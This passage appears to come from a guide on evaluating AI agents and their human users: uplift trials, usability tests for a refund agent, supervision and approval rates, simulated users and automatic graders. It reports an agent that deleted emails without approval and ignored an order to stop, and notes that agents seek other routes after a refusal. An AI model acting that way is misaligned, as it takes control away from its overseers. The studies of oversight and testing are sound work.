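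The reasoning is plausible, but it depends partly on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up, and the 2025 trial is evidence that they can be badly wrong about that. METR calls the new data very weak evidence about the size of any improvement. The study had other faults too. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more participants. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something unrelated while an AI agent was running, so it was unclear how many hours to record. The quality of the finished work also sometimes differed, which a comparison of times doesn't measure.

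METR proposed six ways forward, each of which gives something up:

- Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay, should keep more people in the trial.
- Records of ordinary work, such as transcripts of AI use, avoid the refusals but lack random assignment.
- Better questionnaires, combined with studies of how people spend their time, are cheap but still rely on self-reports.
- Fixed tasks stop participants from choosing what to submit, though the tasks may not resemble their own work.
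- Tests of agents working alone need no participants, and measure what the AI can do without measuring how much it helps anyone.
- Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing removes the incentive to hold back particular tasks. But it makes refusals more likely, and it needs more people to detect the same effect.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later METR pilot of the fixed-task design. Participants had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of roughly 1.8 times. Giving everyone an AI meant that nobody had to agree to work without one, but it also means the result measures the benefit of upgrading, not the benefit of using AI at all. The result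 also comes from a single task.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied a whole company using internal evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted from the published version. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Because there was no comparable group working without AI, that attribution depends on ruling out other causes, such as growth in computing power.

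A reliable estimate of time saved may still not measure value. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, comparing changes at firms that had adopted them with changes at firms that had not yet done so. Programmers became more productive at coding, but the amount of finished software did not rise in proportion. With AI agents, the bottleneck was review, because colleagues took longer to check the code and sent more of it back. A refund agent could create the same bottleneck if it drafts decisions faster than clerks can approve them. The useful measures for the shop are the number of claims it settles correctly and the time it takes to settle them.

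The shop can run its own trial more easily than METR could, because customers do not choose which claims enter it. It could assign each new claim at random to the agent or to the clerks, then compare the share of each group's claims that it settles correctly within a set time. Customers who give up on the agent and phone a clerk must still count in the agent's group. If the shop drops them, the agent will look better than it is, because the data will include only the customers it suited.

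### Choosing a method

A team should use the method that takes the least work and could still settle the decision. To choose between two sets of instructions for an agent, a team usually needs only completion rates, since both versions are tested on the same fixed tasks and a poor choice is easy to reverse. To decide whether staff can stop reviewing a kind of work, the team needs a rubric and should count an output as a success only if it meets every essential point. Side-by-side judgements are good for comparing the tone or presentation of versions that have already proved accurate.

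Deciding whether to replace an existing way of working, or claiming that AI saves time or money, requires knowing what would have happened without the AI. This calls for a randomised trial where possible. The trial has to come before the change, because a shop that has already dismissed its clerks has nobody to compare the agent with.

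## Measuring usability with real people

Most of the scores described so far measure a policy on tasks that a tester has written out in full. Real users leave out details, misread replies and give up halfway. To find out how well the system works when they do, testers have to watch people from the intended group use it.

### What people must be able to do

To operate a policy, people must be able to state what they want, predict what the policy will do, notice its errors, correct it, stop it and take over from it. All six abilities can be measured. The tests below are for the refund agent, whose users are the shop's customers and the clerks who supervise it.

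| Ability | Test | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| State what they want | A customer has an order of three items, one of them broken, and wants a refund for that one. | Share of customers whose request the agent records correctly, and how many messages it takes |
| Predict what it will do | A clerk reads a new claim and says how the agent will handle it. | Share of predictions that match what the agent does |
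| Notice errors | A tester plants a wrong amount or a wrong name in a few of the payments a clerk has to approve. | Share of planted errors the clerk catches, and share of correct payments the clerk refuses |
| Correct it | The agent has the wrong order number. | Share of customers whose correction reaches the order record, and the time it takes |
| Stop it | A tester asks a clerk to halt the agent while it works through a queue. | Seconds until the agent's last action, and payments made in that time |
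| Take over | A clerk receives a half-finished claim. | Share of claims the clerk finishes correctly without questioning the customer again, and the time it takes |

A test of how well people predict the agent's decisions needs a baseline. If the agent approves 85% of claims, a clerk who always predicts approval will be right 85% of the time without understanding the agent. A test of how well people notice errors needs to measure how often they refuse correct payments as well as how often they catch planted errors, because a clerk who refuses every payment will catch every planted error.

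To test how an agent handles corrections, the tester should check the order record as well as the conversation. An agent can apologise, repeat the right order number and then pay against the wrong one. It can also get the number right in its next message and go back to the old one five messages later.

To stop an agent, a person has to notice that something is wrong, reach the control, and wait for the system to halt. Suppose the agent pays a refund every 4 seconds. If a clerk needs 10 seconds to notice a fault and 15 to find the stop button, and the agent takes 5 more to halt, it pays seven more refunds in those 30 seconds. Testing the model alone would miss the 25 seconds the clerk needs.

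SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts how, in February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval. The agent started deleting emails without approval and carried on after she told it to stop. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. The same set-up had worked well for weeks on a smaller test inbox. A stop test should therefore use the device people will have with them and a realistic amount of data. It should also test typing "stop", which works only if the model complies, separately from a control that cuts off the agent's tools.

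Refusing permission may not stop an agent. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. This helps if the person objected to the route, but not if they objected to the goal. The tester should check whether the agent reaches the same result some other way.

How well a clerk can take over from the agent depends on how well they can see what it has already done. A clerk who can't tell whether a refund has gone out may pay it twice, so the results should include duplicate payments. The equivalent test for the robot arm is whether a line worker can clear a fault and restart the arm without calling an engineer.

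### How closely people supervise agents in practice

Most of the field data comes from programmers, because coding agents keep detailed logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to make them public. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work in response to one message. They pushed back after 45.7% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

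So these users made most of their corrections after the agent had finished. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, which leaves little time to interrupt. Waiting to object does little harm when the work is code that nobody has used yet, but it would do more if the agent were issuing refunds. Baumann and colleagues relied on a language model to classify the pushback, and developers who volunteer their logs are early adopters, so other users may behave differently.

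A low interruption rate can mean that the agent is doing well or that nobody is watching. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's own study of Claude Code, reports that new users interrupted 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. Yet experienced users also gave the agent more freedom. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the study found that new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose with experience. Perhaps experienced users have learned to watch for trouble instead of approving every step. We can't tell from the interruption rate whether they supervise better, because it leaves out the errors nobody noticed.

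Approval rates are just as ambiguous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to take an action but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most of the requested actions are harmless, so even a user who checked each one carefully would approve nearly all of them.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study to find out whether people read the requests. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. In each session, one request showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

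Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment, and people may be more careful when their own files are at risk. But the design is good, and the decline over a session is hard to explain except by habit or fatigue.

People do much better when they know what to look for. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Over more than 40,000 plays, the average player caught two thirds of the threats. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. About a third of the commands in the game were threats, but threats are rare in ordinary work. A test that tells clerks to look for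 bad payments and shows them many will overstate how many they would catch on a normal day.

The share of errors that clerks catch is critical for a shop that plans to have them approve each payment. Suppose the agent gets 20 payments wrong in every 1,000. Clerks who catch two thirds of the errors let about 7 through. If they catch 13.6%, they let 17 through, and the approval step adds wages but prevents few errors. Neither catch rate comes from refunds, so the shop would have to measure its own.

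The shop also can't assume that people who review code carefully will check every action carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did this, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely (70% compared with 43%). This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more requests, though the gap remained after adjusting for how much they used agents.

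Some approval requests give people nothing to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the agent's requests showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve several of the riskier actions, and they suggest that seeing the changes gives people something concrete to check. For refunds, a screen that reads "Pay £84 to J. Ortiz for one broken lamp" should work better than one showing the agent's call to the payment tool. The shop can test this by planting the same errors in both screens.

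### Running a user test

Participants should be people who will use the system. The shop's own staff know what the agent can do and how it words things, so they would find it easier to use than customers do. The usability claim in the shop's plan is about first-time customers on phones, including people writing in a second language, so those are the people to recruit. Clerks need a separate test because they use the agent for different tasks.

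A task should put participants in a situation without telling them what to type. If the instructions read "ask for a refund on order 5518 because the lamp arrived broken", participants can copy the sentence and skip the step where real customers have to work out what matters. A better task gives them a photo of the broken lamp and an inbox with the confirmation email and two other orders.

The moderator reads every participant the same introduction and then keeps quiet. If a participant asks what to do next, the moderator tells them to do whatever they would do at home. Once anyone helps the participant, the attempt counts as a failure, though the session can continue in case it reveals other faults. Asking participants to think aloud helps reveal why they get stuck, but it also slows them down, so it belongs in separate sessions from the timed ones.

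Testers should record four things:

- *Success.* The order record decides whether the task succeeded. The tester should also ask whether the participant believes it did, because a customer who wrongly thinks the refund is on its way won't try again.
- *Time.* Attempts that fail count up to the time limit. If testers average only the successful ones, a design that makes slow people give up will look fast.
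- *Errors.* These include the participant's own slips and any of the agent's mistakes that the participant missed.
- *Recovery.* This is the share of errors that participants put right without help, and how long it took them.

Suppose 20 customers each use an agent that gets their order wrong. Sixteen notice the mistake, and 12 of those get it corrected. The success rate is 60%, below the 90% the shop requires. The breakdown is more useful than the total because the two groups of failures need different fixes. Four people never noticed the mistake, so the agent should display the order more clearly. Four others noticed it but could not correct it, so the agent needs a better way to make corrections.

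Small rounds of testing are enough to find faults like these. Five participants give an 87% chance of seeing a problem that affects one user in three. Showing that a system meets a 90% pass bar takes many more people. For medical devices, usability testing is part of a legal safety duty. Most other products face no such requirement, and their developers can be tempted to skip the sessions and send out a questionnaire instead.

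### What questionnaires measure

The most common one is the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke wrote in 1986 at the computer company Digital Equipment Corporation. People rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) after using a system. The odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as "I thought the system was easy to use". The even-numbered ones are unfavourable, such as "I found the system very cumbersome to use". The score is

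SUS = 2.5 × [sum over odd items of (answer − 1) + sum over even items of (5 − answer)]

Each item contributes between 0 and 4 points, so the sum runs from 0 to 40 and the final score from 0 to 100.

For example, someone answers 4, 2, 4, 1, 4, 2, 5, 2, 4, 2. The odd-numbered answers are 4, 4, 4, 5 and 4, which become 3, 3, 3, 4 and 3, or 16 points. The even-numbered answers are 2, 1, 2, 2 and 2, which become 3, 4, 3, 3 and 3, also 16 points. The score is 2.5 × 32 = 80. It is interpreted by comparing it with the scores of other systems, which average about 68 across several hundred published studies. It is not a percentage, so it does not mean that 80% of users succeeded.

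The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures how demanding a task felt. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from perfect to failure, so a high number is bad on all six. In the original version, people rate each scale from 0 to 100, then go through all 15 pairs of scales and say which of the two mattered more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale becomes its weight. Many researchers leave out the pairs and take a plain average, known as the raw score. If a clerk rates an hour of approving payments 60, 10, 70, 30, 50 and 40 on the six scales, the raw score is 43.

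Neither questionnaire can show whether the refund reached the right account, whether the user missed an error, or whether the user could have stopped the agent in an emergency. A customer who believes the refund is coming will give high marks even if it never arrives. A low workload score is also ambiguous, because a clerk who approves everything without reading it would report a low workload too.

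A single workload score can also hide a change in the kind of work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers agreed that agents had reduced their workload. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities, such as reviewing code they had not written, as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents were in both groups.

### Medical advice and where the information was lost

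*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) compared what models could do alone with what people could do with them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

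The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, read a scenario as if the symptoms were their own. They chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers assigned them at random to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers.

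| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with an AI model were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds were 1.76 times as high (confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), so if a third of the AI users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action.

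The conversations show where information was lost. When a model received the whole scenario, it named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. When participants described the scenario in their own words, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. So roughly a quarter of cases went wrong before the model had answered. In at least another 30% of cases, a relevant condition appeared in the conversation but not in the participant's final answer.

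Some of the early loss was due to what people left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those, the participant supplied more later, sometimes because the model asked. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

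The later loss occurred when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. An agent that asked more questions, as a doctor does, would address the early loss but would not help people choose among its suggestions.

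Neither exam questions nor simulated patients, the usual substitutes for real users, would have predicted this. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Simulated patients did much better than real people and named relevant conditions in different scenarios.

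One limit of the study is that participants imagined their symptoms. Someone with a real pain may describe it better and pay more attention to the advice. An answer also counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, which favours long lists. The most important limit is the age of the models. The study ran between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable, so the percentages should not be read as estimates for today's products. Newer models may ask better questions and rank their suggestions more clearly. But the models in this study already knew enough to name a relevant condition nearly every time, so most of the loss would have remained even if they had known more medicine.

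### When better results feel worse

Participants in the medical study got poor results from an interface that was easy to use. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, tested an interface that made people do more of the thinking. At Microsoft Research, 297 workers each wrote two professional briefs with the help of GPT-5.3. For the first brief, about half the workers had an ordinary chat window next to a document. The others also had panels that prompted them to specify their reader, message and aim, and then to break the task into parts. Everyone wrote the second brief without the panels.

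The guided group wrote better briefs. An automatic grader scored each brief from 1 to 4 on seven qualities, and the guided group's average was higher by 0.29 standard deviations on the first brief and 0.21 on the second. The improvement was modest, since at 0.29 standard deviations a randomly chosen brief from the guided group would outscore one from the other group about 58% of the time.

The participants' impressions pointed the other way:

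| First brief | With guidance | Without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Helpfulness of the AI (1 to 5) | 0.34 points lower | |
| Feeling of control (1 to 5) | 0.25 points lower | |

The workload figure comes from NASA-TLX with the physical scale left out. On the second brief, when nobody had the panels, workload and time were about the same in both groups, but the people who had used the panels earlier wrote slightly better. A team that chose between the two interfaces by asking users would have picked the one that produced weaker work.

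That might have been the right choice, depending on what an extra 11 minutes is worth. The gain in quality was small, and a worker who writes briefs all day might prefer to finish more of them. Kewenig and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, and the automatic grader agreed only moderately with human raters. The human raters saw a larger advantage for the guided group, but they read the essays with formatting, and the guided group's essays had more headings. The automatic grader received only plain text, so its smaller estimate is safer.

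About 40% of participants pasted a large part of the task's wording into the chat during the second brief. People may work this way when a manager emails them a request, but a customer with a broken lamp has no such text to paste. This is another reason to present test tasks as situations.

### Telling whether a policy has improved

Users of a policy that learns from feedback also have to judge whether an update has made it better. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested this with 280 people and a game in which an agent moves around a grid, collecting balls worth different amounts and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play, marked the moves they would have made differently, and received an updated policy. Most then saw the old and new policies play side by side and chose which to keep.

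Many updates were harmful. In a comparison group that received every update automatically, about a third of updates failed to improve the average score across 18 boards. The instructions warned participants that updates could be harmful, but their ability to spot one depended on which board they watched. When the update was harmful overall, 42.0% of the people who watched both policies on the board they had just corrected made the right choice, which is worse than chance. Among those who watched the board where the two policies' scores differed most, 72.7% chose correctly.

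The familiar board was misleading because an update can fix the mistake someone pointed out and cause others elsewhere. Satisfaction scores did not reflect the problem, averaging 4.98 for the familiar board and 4.90 for the revealing one. People who saw the familiar board even agreed more strongly that the demonstration had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent.

Finding the most revealing board required a score for each policy on every board, which was easy to get in a game with fixed points. Where such scores exist, evaluators could use them to settle the question without asking anyone. A shop without scores could use a rougher version by running the old and new agents on past claims and showing clerks only the claims the two agents decide differently. Clerks would still need to see how common such claims are, because a large difference on one rare claim may matter less than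 a small difference on hundreds.

*InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) found a similar blind spot among people who trained a policy themselves. Thirty-four people, most with little or no experience of developing AI, taught a policy to drive in a racing game. Half could only demonstrate, and half could also give written instructions. The policies taught with instructions were faster on tracks they had not trained on, but the two groups' expectations for such tracks did not differ significantly. Their SUS scores were nearly identical, at 27.8 in both groups. These appear to be sums before the multiplication by 2.5, which would make the usual score about 69. SUS asked about the teaching system, not the driver it produced, so the scores could be equal even though the policies performed differently. With 17 people in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference in opinion.

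### Which measures predict outcomes

None of these studies followed people into ordinary use to check which early measurements had been right, so the evidence about prediction is indirect. The best candidates for predicting ordinary use come from watching intended users do realistic tasks and recording whether they succeed, whether they catch planted errors, whether their corrections take effect, and how much the agent does before they can stop it. These are small-scale versions of the events that will matter after release. The results can still mislead if the test makes people more or less alert than usual.

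Logs of interruptions and approvals record real behaviour, but they are informative only if the tester knows how many errors there were to catch. The tester can plant a few errors to get that number.

SUS, NASA-TLX and ratings of helpfulness or satisfaction record impressions. These did not match performance in the grid game or the driving study, and for the guided writers they ran opposite to it. Still, Nielsen and Levy found that users mostly prefer the system they perform better with. Impressions may also affect whether people keep using a system, and the guided interface can't improve workers' writing if they switch it off. All this supports the shop's plan to make the 90% success rate a condition of release and only monitor satisfaction, for instance with SUS. If customers succeed but give low scores, the shop should ask them why before they go back to phoning the clerks.

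## Using simulated users and automatic graders

A shop may change its refund agent's instructions several times a week, and it can't recruit new customers to test every change. Most teams therefore use language models in place of people for routine tests. A model is cheap and fast, and it can make the same request a hundred times with no boredom or memory of the last attempt.

In these tests, models play the customer and grade the result. An overly helpful simulated user makes the agent's task easier, and a lenient grader gives credit for bad work. A team should check for each fault separately, even if one model does both jobs.

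### How τ-bench works

τ-bench is the airline and retail benchmark that gave credit to an agent that did nothing. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, describe how each test runs:

1. The simulated customer, originally GPT-4, receives a private task card. One card tells it to be Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief".
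2. The customer and the agent exchange messages. The agent never sees the card, and the customer never sees what the agent does with its tools.
3. The agent follows the shop's written rules and uses 15 tools to look up and change orders.
4. When the customer ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed.

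The score is r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1. For Mei Davis, the agent passes only if it returns the bottle, makes no other change to the database, and includes the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages.

Each card has to allow only one correct ending, or the program would reject valid alternatives. The task writers ran each retail task more than 40 times to find ambiguous cards. The program doesn't check every rule, so an agent that makes the return without asking the customer to confirm can still pass. The score is therefore a completion rate and doesn't show whether the agent followed every rule.

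The simulated customer words its messages differently each time, so repeated runs also test consistency. If c of n runs succeed, the estimated chance that k runs would all succeed is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over tasks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Three successes in four runs give a pass^2 of 3/6, or 50%. GPT-4o, the best model in the original tests, succeeded on 61% of retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Each conversation cost about $0.61, including $0.23 for the simulated customer.

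### How simulated customers differ from real people

These scores are useful to a shop only if the agent would do about as well with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks. Three separate groups covered all the tasks. The same GPT-5.2 agent served both these people and 31 user simulators.

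The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. Simulators tended to supply all the details at once, stay polite and go along with the agent's mistakes. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients also did better than real people.

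To measure the overall likeness, Zhou, Sun and colleagues created the User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

D1 to D4 compare simulated users with people on four kinds of behaviour, and each is the average score for several habits. If a habit has rate M in the simulator and H among people, its score is 200 × min(M, H) / (M + H). For politeness, GPT-4o's rate is 49.0 and people's is 15.3, so the score is 200 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48.

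ECE (expected calibration error) is the average gap between the agent's success with the simulator and its success with people, calculated across five levels of task difficulty and weighted by the number of tasks at each level. Eval is 100 × (1 − the average difference between the simulator's and people's ratings of a conversation), with ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people:

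| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| D1: communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| D2: giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| D3: asking for and giving clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| D4: reacting to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| 100 × (1 − ECE): agent's success | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Eval: ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| USI | 92.7 | 76.0 |

GPT-4o had a lower USI than DeepSeek, at 71.2, but a slightly smaller calibration error. Most of the difference in USI comes from style and ratings, which may matter little to a team that wants only a success rate. Such a team should look at the components before choosing a simulator by its total.

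More capable models were not reliably better simulators. A prompt based on the study's findings, intended to improve GPT-5-mini's simulation, made some of its habits more human but lowered its USI from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks. The human benchmark is also limited because the participants were themselves role-playing and came from a mostly English-speaking US population.

An average can also hide which customers a simulator represents badly. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) gave people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria 18 τ-bench retail tasks, chosen so that the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. The agent's success rate was 50.6% with white speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though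 the second group had only 22 people. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

The calibration error was 11.7 percentage points for the first dialect group and 20.3 for the second. Some of this error probably comes from the study design, because the researchers sorted tasks by the results of five simulated runs. A task that failed all five partly through bad luck would tend to succeed more often with any user when run again. But this applies to both groups, so it does not explain the gap between them.

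The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They attributed the failure to the customer in 62.2% of the conversations with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. A shop that relied on simulation might fix the agent's errors in using tools but never learn that customers misunderstand the agent's questions.

### Checks on the simulator

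Evaluators can check a simulator by testing whether it follows its instructions. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, turned the instructions for 375 tasks into lists of specific criteria. Their User Fidelity Score is the share of conversations in which the simulator meets every criterion that applies. With GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout, the agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across seven simulators. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulator had broken its instructions.

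The simulated users' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. One simulated phone customer opened with its name and number, although the task partly tested whether the agent would ask for them. This fault lowered the agent's success rate by only about 4 percentage points on average, so a team that watched only that rate would probably miss it. But in successful conversations, it reduced the number of tool calls the agent made by about one.

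Jain and Sandhu suggest setting a minimum fidelity score and choosing the cheapest simulator that meets it. With a minimum of 84%, the cheapest was Gemma-31B, which cost less than two cents a conversation. The score needs checking, because the same model wrote the criteria and graded the conversations. The simulator skipped a required action in 54 conversations, and 23 of these still met every criterion. A simulator can also follow its card perfectly without resembling a real customer, who may well give a name and number at once.

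Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested checks of simulator quality by planting ten faults in a simulator, such as changing its goal, removing its requirements or telling it to approve broken work. A good check should give the faulty simulator a lower score. Sets of checks from three earlier studies each caught five or six of the faults, and the behavioural part of the USI caught none. Some combined scores favoured the simulator that approved broken work. The conversations were about making things such as apps and designs, so the USI might do better in customer service, where its creators tested it.

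The proposed replacement checks whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as real users, whether as a group they behave similarly to real users, and whether each one keeps the goal, requirements and manner of the person it represents. Together these three checks caught all ten faults, but the same team designed both the faults and the checks.

In a comparison of six simulators, none came first at every level. The one with the highest overall score ordered 26 of the 36 pairs of agents as real users did. Another got 30 pairs right, though it was less lifelike by both other measures. A team that wants to rank agents should therefore test directly whether a simulator ranks them as real users do.

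A simulated user also needs to do more than sound human, because a convincing one can still have poor judgement. In *SWE-Together* (2026), people tried to pick the real user from pairs of coding conversations and chose the simulated one 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues give an example of poor judgement, in which the simulator asked two agents for a logo and a banner. One agent made the images and the other only supplied prompts for making them, but the simulator called both results "perfect".

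### What a grader needs to see

τ-bench avoids this problem by having a program check the database, but people often disagree with the program. The participants recruited by Zhou, Sun and colleagues judged 70.6% of the conversations that it failed to be successful. They judged 33% of those it passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency and other qualities were almost the same whether the agent had passed or failed.

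The program can be wrong, for instance when an agent solves the problem in an acceptable way the task writer didn't expect. Customers can also misjudge the result, because they can't see the database. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, had three people rate 150 conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Of the conversations they found satisfactory, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. Their satisfaction therefore didn't indicate whether the agent had done the task.

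An automatic grader with access to the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls did better. On a larger set of conversations, 20.0% of those it approved had failed, compared with 40.2% of all the conversations. So a program should check the refund agent's payments where possible, and a grader should have access to the order record as well as the conversation. Customers' ratings are still the right evidence for whether the agent was pleasant to deal with.

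### Measuring agreement with people

Where no program can check the work, testers compare an automatic grader's verdicts with people's. Suppose a clerk and a grader each judge the same 100 replies:

| | Grader: acceptable | Grader: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk: acceptable | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Clerk: unacceptable | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

They agree on 89 replies, which sounds good until one notices that a grader that accepted everything would agree with the clerk on 90. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

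κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.89. If the clerk and the grader judged independently but kept the same totals, they would both accept 0.90 × 0.91 of the replies and both reject 0.10 × 0.09. These add up to a chance agreement, p_e, of 0.828. Kappa is therefore 0.062 / 0.172, or 0.36. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the grader that accepts everything scores.

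Kappa can be misleading too. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard version penalises a small disagreement as heavily as a large one, as *PsychoSafe* (2026) points out, so testers often use a weighted version. An overall kappa can also hide poor agreement on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) examined replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three models had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

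A grader that does well on a public benchmark may not do well on a team's own task. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders and found that Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on a benchmark of human preferences but second to last on one with objectively correct answers.

Human ratings can also be unreliable. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated models' answers. At least 47 used five or fewer raters, and 22 of those used only one or two. The most commonly reported limitation was that the ratings were subjective. Studies used "usefulness" to mean different things, five did not define their criteria, and some raters had trouble telling neighbouring scores apart.

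Testers should measure how well people agree with each other before judging a grader. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human rater. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea for cases where different people rate different items. It replaces one member of a panel with the model and checks that the panel's agreement does not fall by more than a set margin. About 100 items are often enough. But a poor grader may pass if the people barely agree, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) notes that uncertain human labels can make a machine look as good as a person. Testers should address this by making the rubric clearer.

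### Known biases and how to correct them

Some graders favour the answer in a particular position. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent when it judged the same pairs of answers again, yet its choices between positions were 19 percentage points from an even split. Consistency alone is therefore not evidence of accuracy. Testers can show the grader each pair in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the verdict changes.

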